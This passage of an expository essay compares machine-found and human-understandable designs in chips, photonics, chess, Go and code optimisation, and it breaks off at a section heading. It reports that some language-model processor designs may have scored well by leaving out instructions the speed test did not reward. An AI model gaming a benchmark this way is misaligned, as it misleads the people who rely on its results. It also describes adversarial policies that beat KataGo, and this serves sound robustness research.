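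The laws of electromagnetism can be used to calculate the response of any shape, but no general formula gives the shape that will produce a desired response. Several shapes may produce the same response, and some responses may be impossible. So the computer proposes a shape, then repeatedly calculates its response and improves the shape.

*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, by Sengupta's group at Princeton, describes conventional design, in which an engineer picks an arrangement of known elements and then tunes it, by trial sweeps or from experience, until signals pass between its connections as intended. Picking the arrangement first narrows the range of possible designs. Inverse design skips that step and searches for a layout instead. A neural network can speed up the search by learning from simulated examples to estimate a layout's response.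 Testing candidates on the network is much quicker than simulating each one in full.

*Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) combines a network of this type with a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search. The amplifier's output stage has to match impedances, combine the power of two transistors, correct their phases and vary the load on them. A conventional designer can give these jobs to separate sections, but the search produced one patch of pixels that does all of them. The layout is hard to read because no part of it has a job of its own. The finished amplifier had a measured output of 44 dBm (about 25 watts) that stayed within 0.3 decibels across its frequency range.

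The public claims for Sengupta's own circuits, published in 2024, go further than the public comparisons support. Wireless Design Online (2025) repeats the university's statement that the designs often improve markedly on even the best standard chips, and that work which once took weeks now takes hours. No one can quantify the improvement without testing the circuits against a named rival on the same terms. According to Electronics For You, Sengupta acknowledges that the system also produces faulty layouts, which people still have to catch. If people cannot understand the good layouts, they can hardly spot the faulty ones by eye, so they have to rely on simulation and measurement.

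A group at the University of Southern California designs chip components without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes doctoral student Vinay Chenna's program, which divides a component into pixels on as many as seven stacked layers of metal. The program starts from a layout people can understand, such as a spiral. It flips a pixel at random, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change only if performance improves. Chenna puts the number of possible layouts for one component at 10^324 and estimates that generating enough training data for a neural network would take decades.

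A foundry has made Chenna's chips by its standard process, and they work. One is a millimetre-wave power amplifier with an efficiency above 30%. Chenna says he cannot explain why the shapes work. His supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, says he cannot explain why the computer's version is better than his own.

That is a very clear report, from people qualified to judge, of a design people don't understand, but it is weaker evidence about performance. Gruet's article is a university press release, and it gives no figure for the best conventional amplifier at the same frequency and in the same manufacturing process. It also credits much of the gain in performance and size to using several metal layers, where earlier work of this kind, including Princeton's, used one. An engineer could also use several layers in a design that people understand. The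 program may not find the best possible design, although the release says it runs until it does. It tries thousands of layouts out of 10^324 and only accepts improvements, so it can easily stop at a layout that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

### Smaller parts for guiding light

The numbers are better for photonic chips, which carry signals as light along narrow channels called waveguides. In May 2026, a team from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light and Harvard reported three computer-designed components in *Nature Communications*. The components use silicon nitride, a material that loses little light. *Inverse-designed silicon nitride nanophotonics* describes inverse design as gradient-based optimisation, though press coverage credits AI.

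This is practical because two simulations per wavelength give the whole gradient, however many thousands of points the design has. One sends light forwards through the device from the input, and the other sends it backwards from the desired output. Combining the two fields at any point shows how the score would change if there were slightly more material there.

The familiar way to separate two colours of light is a directional coupler, in which two waveguides run side by side and light leaks from one to the other. For identical waveguides, the fraction that has crossed after a length L is

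P = sin²(κL)

where κ depends on the wavelength. The designer picks a length at which one colour has crossed over completely and the other has crossed and come back. Because κ often differs only a little between the two colours, the waveguides have to run together for a long way. This design is thoroughly legible, and the formula that makes it so also explains why it is large.

The computer's version is a small, irregular pattern of holes and ridges. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond Human Intuition*, reports that the smallest splitter fits in a square five micrometres on a side and takes up 50 to 300 times less area than directional couplers for the same task. A second component, which sorts light by the spatial pattern of its beam, is about 500 times smaller than conventional ones. The third is a mirror a few micrometres across that reflects up to 98.5% of the light. Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed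 Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition* says all three are about 500 times smaller, which conflicts with Fischer's figures for the splitter.

Toby Bi, one of the lead researchers, says the result is "often one no human would have drawn". As with the antenna, the team could calculate how each shape would behave before making it. They also built manufacturing limits into the search, including the smallest feature a factory can produce and some tolerance for error.

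A factor of 50 is hard to explain by a weak baseline, so if requiring an understandable design gives up a lot in any hardware case, it probably does in this one. But the factor is for area alone. A designer choosing a splitter also cares how much light it wastes and how cleanly it separates the colours, and the announcements don't compare the small and large versions on either. The large versions are also conventional parts that nobody had tried to shrink as far. According to Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'*, the team has yet to combine the components into a complete optical circuit, where small losses in each part would add up.

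### Circuit changes proposed by language models

Gains in digital circuits are much smaller. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its language models had improved parts of Jalapeño, the company's first chip for running AI models. The team estimates that changes the models proposed reduced the area of standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic, by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit, which do most of the chip's arithmetic. OpenAI says the changes have since been shown to work in the manufactured chip.

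OpenAI also reports an improvement of up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area for blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor. It says that AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily. On AMD's next main processor, the gains were in single digits. All these figures come from OpenAI, which has models to sell, and the 14% is for the best block. But AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacturing, which is expensive, and this suggests that AMD considers them worthwhile.

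OpenAI explains that the models found ways to share hardware between operations, store fewer intermediate results and divide calculations differently between clock cycles. Any chip designer would recognise these as standard techniques for saving area or time. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one cycle instead of two.

In remarks quoted by Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI's co-founder doubts that any of the chip optimisations its models found were beyond human designers. He says the company's experts would look at one afterwards and say it "was on my list", but behind some 20 other things, and that they would have taken another month to reach it. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) adds that the models started from components that engineers had already optimised.

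If Brockman is right, the headline 13% gain came from trying more ideas than the engineers had time for, and a rule that allowed only changes an engineer could explain would have kept nearly all of it. The engineers would have had to spend hours on the explanations.

### Equivalence checking

Chip makers can use a changed circuit before anyone can explain it, because they can often prove that it does the same thing as the original. For example, "(a and b) or (a and c)" takes three logic gates, but it can be replaced with "a and (b or c)", which takes two. Each of the three inputs is either 0 or 1, so the proof only requires checking that the two circuits agree on all eight combinations.

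Real circuits have far too many combinations for that. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2^64 pairs, and a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Equivalence checking replaces the tests with a proof. The software feeds the same input x to the old circuit f and the new circuit g, and joins their outputs with a gate that gives 1 only when they differ. It then asks whether

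f(x) ⊕ g(x) = 1 for any x,

where ⊕ stands for that gate. A program called a satisfiability solver looks for such an input, ruling out huge groups of inputs at a time by logical deduction. If it finds one, the engineers have an exact example of the error. If it proves that none exists, the two circuits agree on every possible input, and it doesn't matter whether the change came from an engineer, a language model or a random mutation.

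Proving that two circuits are equivalent is easiest when they share many internal points, because the software can match those first and work outwards. Thoroughly rearranged multipliers are notoriously hard to check. When the timing changes, as it did for the multiplier that went from two cycles to one, engineers must also specify which output of the new circuit corresponds to which output of the old. OpenAI says its model used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to verify that each rewrite preserved the behaviour of its block. It doesn't name the method, but equivalence checking is the standard one.

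Nobody has to explain why a rewritten adder works to know how much area it saves either, because the design software reports the saving directly. The proof and this measurement give a buyer most of the information they would want about the adder.

Equivalence checks work only where a trusted original exists. OpenAI also asked its models to design two small processors from written requirements, and checked the results by simulation, which tests a sample of cases. All five models scored higher on this task than on improving the existing processors. OpenAI concedes that part of the advantage may come from omitting instructions and performance counters that the originals had and the speed test did not reward. An equivalence check against the original would have caught any missing instruction, but would also have rejected a genuinely new design.

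The proof also doesn't cover a circuit's physical behavior. It treats the circuit as pure logic, which is safe only if designers follow the usual digital rules on feedback and timing. Two ancestors of Thompson's tone circuit had identical logic diagrams but behaved differently, and an equivalence checker would have accepted one as a replacement for the other.

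## Chess and Go programs with and without human knowledge

In the hardware cases, designs that people don't understand were rarely tested on equal terms against designs that they do. Chess programs allow better comparisons because they have played each other under exact rules for decades and the results are public. From August 2020 to August 2023, the free chess program Stockfish contained two ways of judging a position, one written by people and one learned by a neural network, so testers could play one against the other.

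### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine combines a search, which works through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which gives a number to each position where the search stops. Write e(s) for the evaluation of position s from the point of view of the player about to move. In the simplest kind of search, the value of a position after looking n half-moves ahead is

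V₀(s) = e(s)

Vₙ(s) = max over legal moves m of −Vₙ₋₁(s after m)

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. The Stockfish team explains that a full search of this kind can look only about eight to ten half-moves ahead, even at millions of positions a second, because there are usually more than 20 legal moves at each step. Stockfish looks much further ahead by abandoning most lines early. At great depths it follows an average of only about 1.5 moves at each half-move.

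The hand-written evaluation added up terms for chess concepts such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Experts wrote the terms and tuned them in test games. Players could understand the evaluation because they could look up, for example, how much a passed pawn was worth. The engine's choice of move was harder to understand, because it could depend on one position out of millions, 20 half-moves ahead. But the engine printed the line of play it expected, and a strong player could usually see from that what the move was for.

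The neural network, known as NNUE, came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its original inputs were little more than a list of which piece stands on which square, and its output is a single number. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, it was trained on millions of positions with the evaluations that a moderately deep search had given them. It therefore learned to estimate in one step roughly what a search would return. A chess move changes only a few of the inputs, so the engine can recalculate only part of the network. Even so, Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, part of the engine's documentation, says the engine runs roughly half as fast with the network as without it.

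### The gain from Stockfish's network

Chess players compare strength on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If one player is d points ahead, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of E = 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 1/1.56, or about 64%. Over 100 games, that could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

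Before the switch, the developers tested the network against the hand-written evaluation in 60,000 very fast games, with ten seconds per player and another tenth of a second per move. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Its score was

(24,193 + 27,264/2) / 60,000 = 63.0%

which corresponds to a lead of 92.8 points, give or take 2.1. With twice the time and eight processor threads, the lead over 40,000 games was 89.5 points. The network achieved this when it was brand new, against an evaluation that programmers had been tuning for about 12 years. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the whole gain of the first release with the network at about 130 points over the release before it.

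The network version's lead then grew. Stockfish's documentation describes the hand-written evaluation as about 250 rating points weaker by the time the developers deleted it in August 2023. That gap gives the network version an expected score of 81%. *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (Pohl, 2025), which rated Stockfish 16 with each evaluation for an independent list, found a gap of 295 points, or an expected score of 85%.

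Jörg Oster, replying to Pohl on the same forum, objected that the developers had by then adapted the search to the network, and that those changes might not help the hand-written evaluation. Another reply, perhaps unintentionally, supports him by pointing to an entry on Pohl's list called "Stockfish final HCE" (for handcrafted evaluation), apparently the last version from before the network. It was rated 3470, while Stockfish 16 with the hand-written evaluation was rated 3484. If the entry is that version, three years of work on the search gave the old evaluation only 14 points.

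A chess engine therefore probably loses somewhere between 90 and 295 Elo points by using an evaluation that people can understand instead of a neural network. The lower figure comes from comparing a mature evaluation of the understandable kind with an immature network. For the higher one, the network was mature and the other evaluation had received little attention for three years. The size of the gap also depends on testing conditions. Engines of similar strength draw most of their games, which keeps Elo differences small. In the Stockfish team's example, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but is worth only about 60 points under the Elo formula. Pohl starts his games from openings that favour one side, which reduces draws and widens the differences.

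The hand-written version was already far stronger than any human, so a gap of 100 or 300 points would matter little to somebody who wants to check their own games. In a tournament between engines, it would usually decide the result.

Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the hand-written evaluation. In the long games that Pohl (2026) uses to compare releases, the rating rose from 3811 for Stockfish 16 to 3905 for Stockfish 19 (September 2026). The Stockfish team claimed gains of up to 46 points for version 18 and up to 44 for version 19, while Pohl measured gains of 29 and 30.

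Some human knowledge has since returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. People chose these because they matter in chess, but training still sets the weight of each one. The network trains on hundreds of billions of positions. Their values now come from the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

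The score that users see has also changed. An evaluation of +1 used to mean an advantage of about one pawn. The network's output is much less closely tied to material, so since version 15.1 the Stockfish team has scaled it to make +1 mean a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent. Users can check this forecast against game results, but no one can divide it into separate amounts for the pawns and the king.

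### Move 37

Go was much harder than chess to program by hand. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and a player captures a connected group by filling the last empty point next to it. A group's survival can depend on stones on the far side of the board, and programmers never found a good way to evaluate this with hand-written code.

DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate the chance of winning. Both guided a Monte Carlo tree search, which searches the most promising lines more deeply than others. The networks learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of over 1,000 points, although the estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single loss. That lead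 is far larger than the one in chess, but the rival Go programs had far less money and computing power behind them.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players normally made this kind of move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take too much territory underneath. Some commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo's network estimated the probability of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000.

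Professionals soon worked out that the move traded territory at the side for influence over the centre, where it proved useful later in the game. Dharna and colleagues credit the move with opening up new strategies to people who play and study Go.

Professionals were soon able to explain AlphaGo's move 37, but they were explaining one choice in one position. AlphaGo chose that point over the ordinary moves because of its networks' estimates for thousands of possible future positions, and nobody has restated those estimates as rules that a player could apply in the next game. Someone who understands move 37 still can't reliably predict when AlphaGo would play another move like it. Researchers have, however, extracted some chess concepts from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

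### AlphaZero's matches with Stockfish

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, without any human games. Its single network gives a probability p(m) for each move and an estimate v of the result. A tree search uses both to produce better move probabilities π(m), and the program plays against itself with these until the game ends in a result z of 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

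(z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m)

along with a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part is the error in the predicted result, and the second part falls as the network's immediate suggestions get closer to what the search produced. Nothing in the formula refers to the value of a queen.

In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the conditions. Stockfish had exactly one minute for each move, so it couldn't use the method its developers had worked hard on for deciding when to think longer. It also had very little memory for storing positions for a program running on 64 threads, and the version was a year old. AlphaZero ran on specialised processors,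 so it was hard to tell how much of its lead came from hardware.

DeepMind answered most of these complaints in a paper in *Science* a year later. It reported a match of 1,000 games in which each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had much more memory than in the first match. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of about 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. DeepMind also reported victories over a newer Stockfish and over one with a strong opening book. The smaller lead doesn't prove that the first match was unfair, since longer time limits produce more draws, but the second match is the better measurement. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's evaluation of each position must have been much more accurate.

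Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, still used only a hand-written evaluation, but its developers rated it 150 points above the version that lost to AlphaZero. By these figures, an evaluation people could understand, combined with a better search, had more than made up AlphaZero's lead about two years after the first match. Nobody can confirm this, because AlphaZero never played Stockfish 11. Ratings from games between versions of the same engine also tend to exaggerate the gain against other opponents.

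Leela Chess Zero later became Stockfish's challenger in most finals of the major engine tournaments, according to the Stockfish team's announcement of version 16, and Stockfish usually won. Stockfish, the most successful engine, combines a search that people wrote with an evaluation that nobody can read.

### What professional Go players learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program preferred. The smaller the gap, the better they rated the human decision. Decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation,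 and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

The study shows that people can benefit from an evaluation they cannot read, but it is weaker evidence that they understand it. A program judged the play, so a player who had memorised the openings it rated highly would score well without knowing why they work. Memorisation would also explain two findings from other research cited in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026): players converged on fewer patterns, and professional openings changed fastest soon after AlphaGo and then settled.

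Cerioli and colleagues studied whole games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end. They then added a stone at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. They repeated this to build a matrix of how strongly parts of the board depended on each other. They used its largest eigenvalue as a measure of tension, which is high when one move can affect several fights at once.

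Modern Go professionals play with more tension than their predecessors, and nearly as much as a strong neural program. The rise began around 2008, when earlier search programs were improving, but peaked in the years just after AlphaGo. Copying a simple habit, such as playing further from the previous move, doesn't explain it, since professionals now play slightly closer to the previous move. This makes the rise better evidence of real learning than a change of openings. But professionals still haven't matched the programs' accuracy. In balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily into the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while those of tournament programs seem to stay low.

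### Superhuman programs that lost to a weak player

ELF OpenGo, a program that follows AlphaZero's method, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Yet it often mishandled ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board that a beginner can follow to the end. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) points out that teachers show ladders to novices. KataGo's developer, David Wu, dealt with such weaknesses partly by adding a hand-made input that marks stones a ladder can capture. Stockfish's programmers later added threats as an input in a similar way.

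Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for other weaknesses by training a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its likely reply in any position, but could not see the network's weights. The first version exploited the strict scoring rules for computer Go by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

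Researchers trained a new adversary against a patched version of the Go program KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

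The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but its results against a program that beats professionals put it more than 600 Elo points above that program. No single rating can describe its strength.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and copied the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. Other people have since repeated the attack against several programs. The attack takes some skill to set up, but a novice can easily learn to defend against it.

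KataGo could not learn this so easily. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with such rings. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a later network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's continued training of KataGo on ring positions. The May 2024 network lost 56% of games to a new adversary, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender lost 81% of games to a freshly trained adversary when it searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which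 combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined both types in one network and cut the attack's measured success from 70% to 24%. They tested it on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result concerns a known attack. KataGo's first defence also worked against the known attack and failed only when researchers retrained the adversary.

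Nobody has established the cause. Wu has suggested that the network learned a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself is scored in training on positions that arise between two copies of the same player, so serious errors in other positions don't lower its score. Even high average strength is therefore weak evidence of how well it plays those other positions. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness.

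Programs that people can understand also miss things. Stockfish's hand-written search discards over 90% of moves, and it misses some short checkmates that a simple search would find. But its programmers can explain why and tell users the kinds of positions in which its analysis is less reliable.

### How far games resemble engineering

The rules of a game define success exactly, so an engine that wins has done what its makers wanted. An amplifier, by contrast, can score well in simulation and still overheat. But KataGo's early passing shows that even in games, a small difference between the computer's rules and ordinary play can matter.

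Games also take very little computing to simulate. Stockfish's developers could run 60,000 games to measure the network's lead to within about two points, while the people who evolved spacecraft antennas could measure only a few of them. A design that people understand may be more valuable when tests are scarce, because engineers then have to reason about conditions they have not tried. In chess, testing can replace much of that reasoning, at least for judging average strength.

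When a chess or Go program fails, the only harm is a lost game, so developers can release an evaluation that people don't understand as soon as it wins its tests and fix it later. A power station operator could not accept a safety estimate that stayed at 99% until one step before a disaster.

It is uncertain whether other designs that people don't understand share KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues, however, expected Go to be easier to defend than most fields, because an attacker has few legal moves and the programs train by competing. Most machine-found hardware has no opponent searching for conditions that make it fail, so failures are less likely but weak points also remain undiscovered.

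## Machine-found code against hand-written code and compilers

Outsiders can re-test a machine-found program more easily than a machine-found circuit, because anyone with the same kind of processor can run and time it. In June 2023, DeepMind publicised a machine-found routine for sorting three numbers, and within two months a programmer responded with plain code that ran faster.

The usual baseline for machine-found code is a compiler, which translates code people write into a processor's instructions. A compiler applies many small hand-written rules in turn and doesn't look for the best possible result, so an automatic search may find better code. A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that computes a given function. An autotuner generates many versions of a program, times them on the target machine and keeps the fastest. A learned compiler heuristic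 is a rule produced by training that replaces one of the compiler's hand-written decision rules and leaves the rest of the compiler unchanged.

### A sign function in four instructions

Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer* describes a program that tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one computed the required function. The paper's main example is the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A standard compiler needed nine instructions for it. Most programmers would use eight, with comparisons and jumps, and clever ones could manage six. The search found a version with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps.

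The four instructions use two of the processor's registers, which each hold one number. At the start, register d0 holds x and d1 can hold anything. The instructions also use the carry bit. Each instruction sets it to 1 if an addition overflows 32 bits or a subtraction has to borrow, and to 0 otherwise. The processor stores a negative number such as −3 as 2³² − 3, so doubling a negative number always overflows and sets the carry bit to 1.

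| Instruction | x = −3 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add d0 to itself | d0 = −6, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 |
| Subtract d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| Replace d0 with 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = 5, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| Add d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

In the second row, d1 minus itself is always 0, so only the carry is left, and d1 becomes −1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others. Only the carry from the third instruction is used, and it is 1 whenever x is not zero. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds that carry.

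A few lines of explanation are enough to predict the output of such programs for almost any input, although Massalin calls their logic "really convoluted". The exception is −2,147,483,648, the most negative number that fits in the register, which overflows to 0 when doubled. The program still returns −1, because the carry left by the second instruction makes the third one borrow. Massalin's explanation would give the wrong answer here, because it says the third instruction sets the carry only when d0 isn't zero.

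His tests would not have caught a mistake there, since they covered only the numbers from −1,024 to 1,024. He had started with a logical proof for every candidate, but that method could check only about 40 programs a second, while running them on test inputs could check 50,000. He dropped the proof and read the winning programs himself, which was practical because they were short. The search took several hours to reach programs of 12 instructions.

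Massalin also learned from the output that the first two instructions of the sign function, which reappeared in a program for absolute values, could serve programmers as a standard way to extract a number's sign. Massalin found the superoptimizer most useful for small pieces of a hand-written program, where the programmer keeps the overall logic readable.

### STOKE and Montgomery multiplication

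Trying every sequence becomes hopeless as programs get longer. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, describe STOKE, which searches at random instead. For an original program T and a candidate rewrite R, the cost is

c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T)

The first term runs both programs on test inputs, 32 by default, and counts how many bits of the output differ. The second estimates running time from the average delay of each instruction. At each step, STOKE makes a random change, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one. It always keeps a change that lowers the cost, and keeps one that raises the cost by Δ with probability

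exp(−βΔ)

With β = 0.1, the setting they used, the search accepts a change that raises the cost by 10 about 37% of the time. Accepting some bad changes helps the search leave a program that no single change can improve.

Counting wrong bits gives a partly correct program some credit, but it can also lead the search toward a wrong program. In one benchmark, the program must round a number up to the next power of two. The correct answer has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit on every test. STOKE never found a correct program for that task from scratch, although it could improve an existing one.

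STOKE did best on Montgomery multiplication, a step in the encryption library OpenSSL. The compiler gcc, with full optimisation, built a 128-bit product from four 64-bit multiplications. STOKE's version used a single processor instruction that produces the whole product, and was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times as fast. No series of small improvements leads from the compiler's method to this one, so STOKE had to start from random instructions and ignore speed until it found a correct program.

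OpenSSL also contained a version that an expert had written by hand in assembly, the readable form of processor instructions. STOKE's code was 60% faster than the compiler's but only slightly faster than the expert's. The expert's code is the better guide to how much speed is lost by keeping code legible, and that loss was close to zero. STOKE's code isn't really illegible either, since a programmer who knows the multiplication instruction can see why it is faster.

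On another benchmark, the machine's version was easier to read than the human one. The task was to turn a into b, b into c and c into a. The source code used a bit-manipulation trick from a well-known programming book, and gcc translated it literally. STOKE replaced it with two comparisons and two conditional moves, which matches how most people would describe the task. STOKE did worse than gcc on a routine that walks through a linked list, because its version copied a pointer to and from memory on every pass of the loop. The compiler avoided this by putting the pointer in a register before the loop. STOKE couldn't make that change because it could only rewrite stretches of code without loops.

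### AlphaDev on short and long lists

DeepMind's AlphaDev, an extension of AlphaZero, writes sorting routines by playing a game in which each move adds an instruction. The reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) applied it to routines for three, four or five numbers. A general sorting program divides a long list into small pieces and calls routines like these many times.

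The new routines in the C++ standard library of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, improved sorting speed by up to 70% for lists of five numbers and by about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms* reports that sorting time fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds for five integers, from 10.5 to 9.5 for 16, and from 61.4 to 60.8 for 262,144. These times must be per number, since no processor sorts a quarter of a million numbers in 61 nanoseconds. The reductions are about 71%, 10% and 1%.

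The saving is small on long lists because the short routines do only a little of the work. If a part of a program takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program saves

f(1 − 1/s)

of its time. A 70% saving in the part and a 1.7% saving overall would mean that the short sorts had taken about 2.4% of the time.

Most of the 70% saving probably came from avoiding branches, a technique that programmers already knew. At a branch, the processor has to guess which instruction comes next, and it loses time if it guesses wrong. The new routines contain no branches. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had reported significant speedups from branch-free short sorts eight years earlier. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the lack of branches and a new trick they call the swap move, but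 the swap move removes one instruction each time it applies, so it can hardly account for much of the saving.

AlphaDev's sorting routines also matched or beat branch-free human designs, a much stronger baseline. They needed 17 instructions instead of 18 for three numbers, 28 for four, the same as the human design, and 42 instead of 46 for five. Among routines that accept any list up to a given length, AlphaDev's versions ran 3.9% faster for up to three numbers, 5.3% faster for up to four and 5.8% faster for up to five. The gain was larger for decoding a common data format, where AlphaDev's routine was about three times as fast as the human one for single values.

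People can also explain the main discoveries, so an engineer would have had good reason to use them however they were found. A standard routine computes the smallest of A, B and C even though an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C. The swap move computes the smaller of A and B instead. For lists of up to four numbers, AlphaDev's routine sorts the first three and then inserts the fourth, while the human version has a separate routine for each length. DeepMind's team translated the three fixed-length routines into C++, and LLVM's reviewers accepted them into the library.

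### Later searches for sorting code

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by exhaustive search that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. Neri (2023) gave two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches, and it looks up the right order in a small table. The exhaustive search presumably covered only the instructions that AlphaDev could use.

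Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that makes three comparisons and swaps numbers when needed. Recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine, yet it ran between 1.06 and 1.29 times as fast as that routine in his tests, depending on the compiler and processor. He thinks somebody had very likely written it before. For this task, the best design in the comparison was one that people can understand, though part of its lead may come from the way he ran the tests. AlphaDev's routine was a fixed block of assembly, which a compiler can't rearrange to suit the code around it. Real programs that use the assembly have the same disadvantage.

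AlphaDev's search method wasn't essential either. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, used A* search, a classical method that explores the most promising partial solutions first. They judged progress by how many different orderings of the numbers a partial program still had to handle. Their fastest settings, which can discard some good solutions, took 97 milliseconds on a notebook computer to find a routine for sorting three numbers, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five. They give AlphaDev's times as 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17 hours, on a cluster of specialised processors. They took these times from published results because DeepMind hadn't released the code.

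The A* search also listed every shortest routine of this type for three numbers. There are 5,602, but many differ only in instruction order or register names, and the whole set uses just 23 different combinations of instructions. For four numbers, Ullrich and Hack spent two weeks ruling out every program of 19 instructions, so 20 is the minimum. That count excludes the four instructions that load the numbers from memory and the four that store them. Including these, the minimum is 28, the length of both AlphaDev's routine and the human one, so the human design was already as short as possible with these instructions.

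AlphaDev had an advantage when nobody supplied a good starting point. Mankowitz and colleagues adapted STOKE's method to sorting and found that, starting from a nearly optimal human program, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length routines with less computing, but it failed to find the best programs when it started from nothing. AlphaDev also did better on routines with branches, where a shorter program isn't reliably faster.

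### Autotuners and unexplained constants

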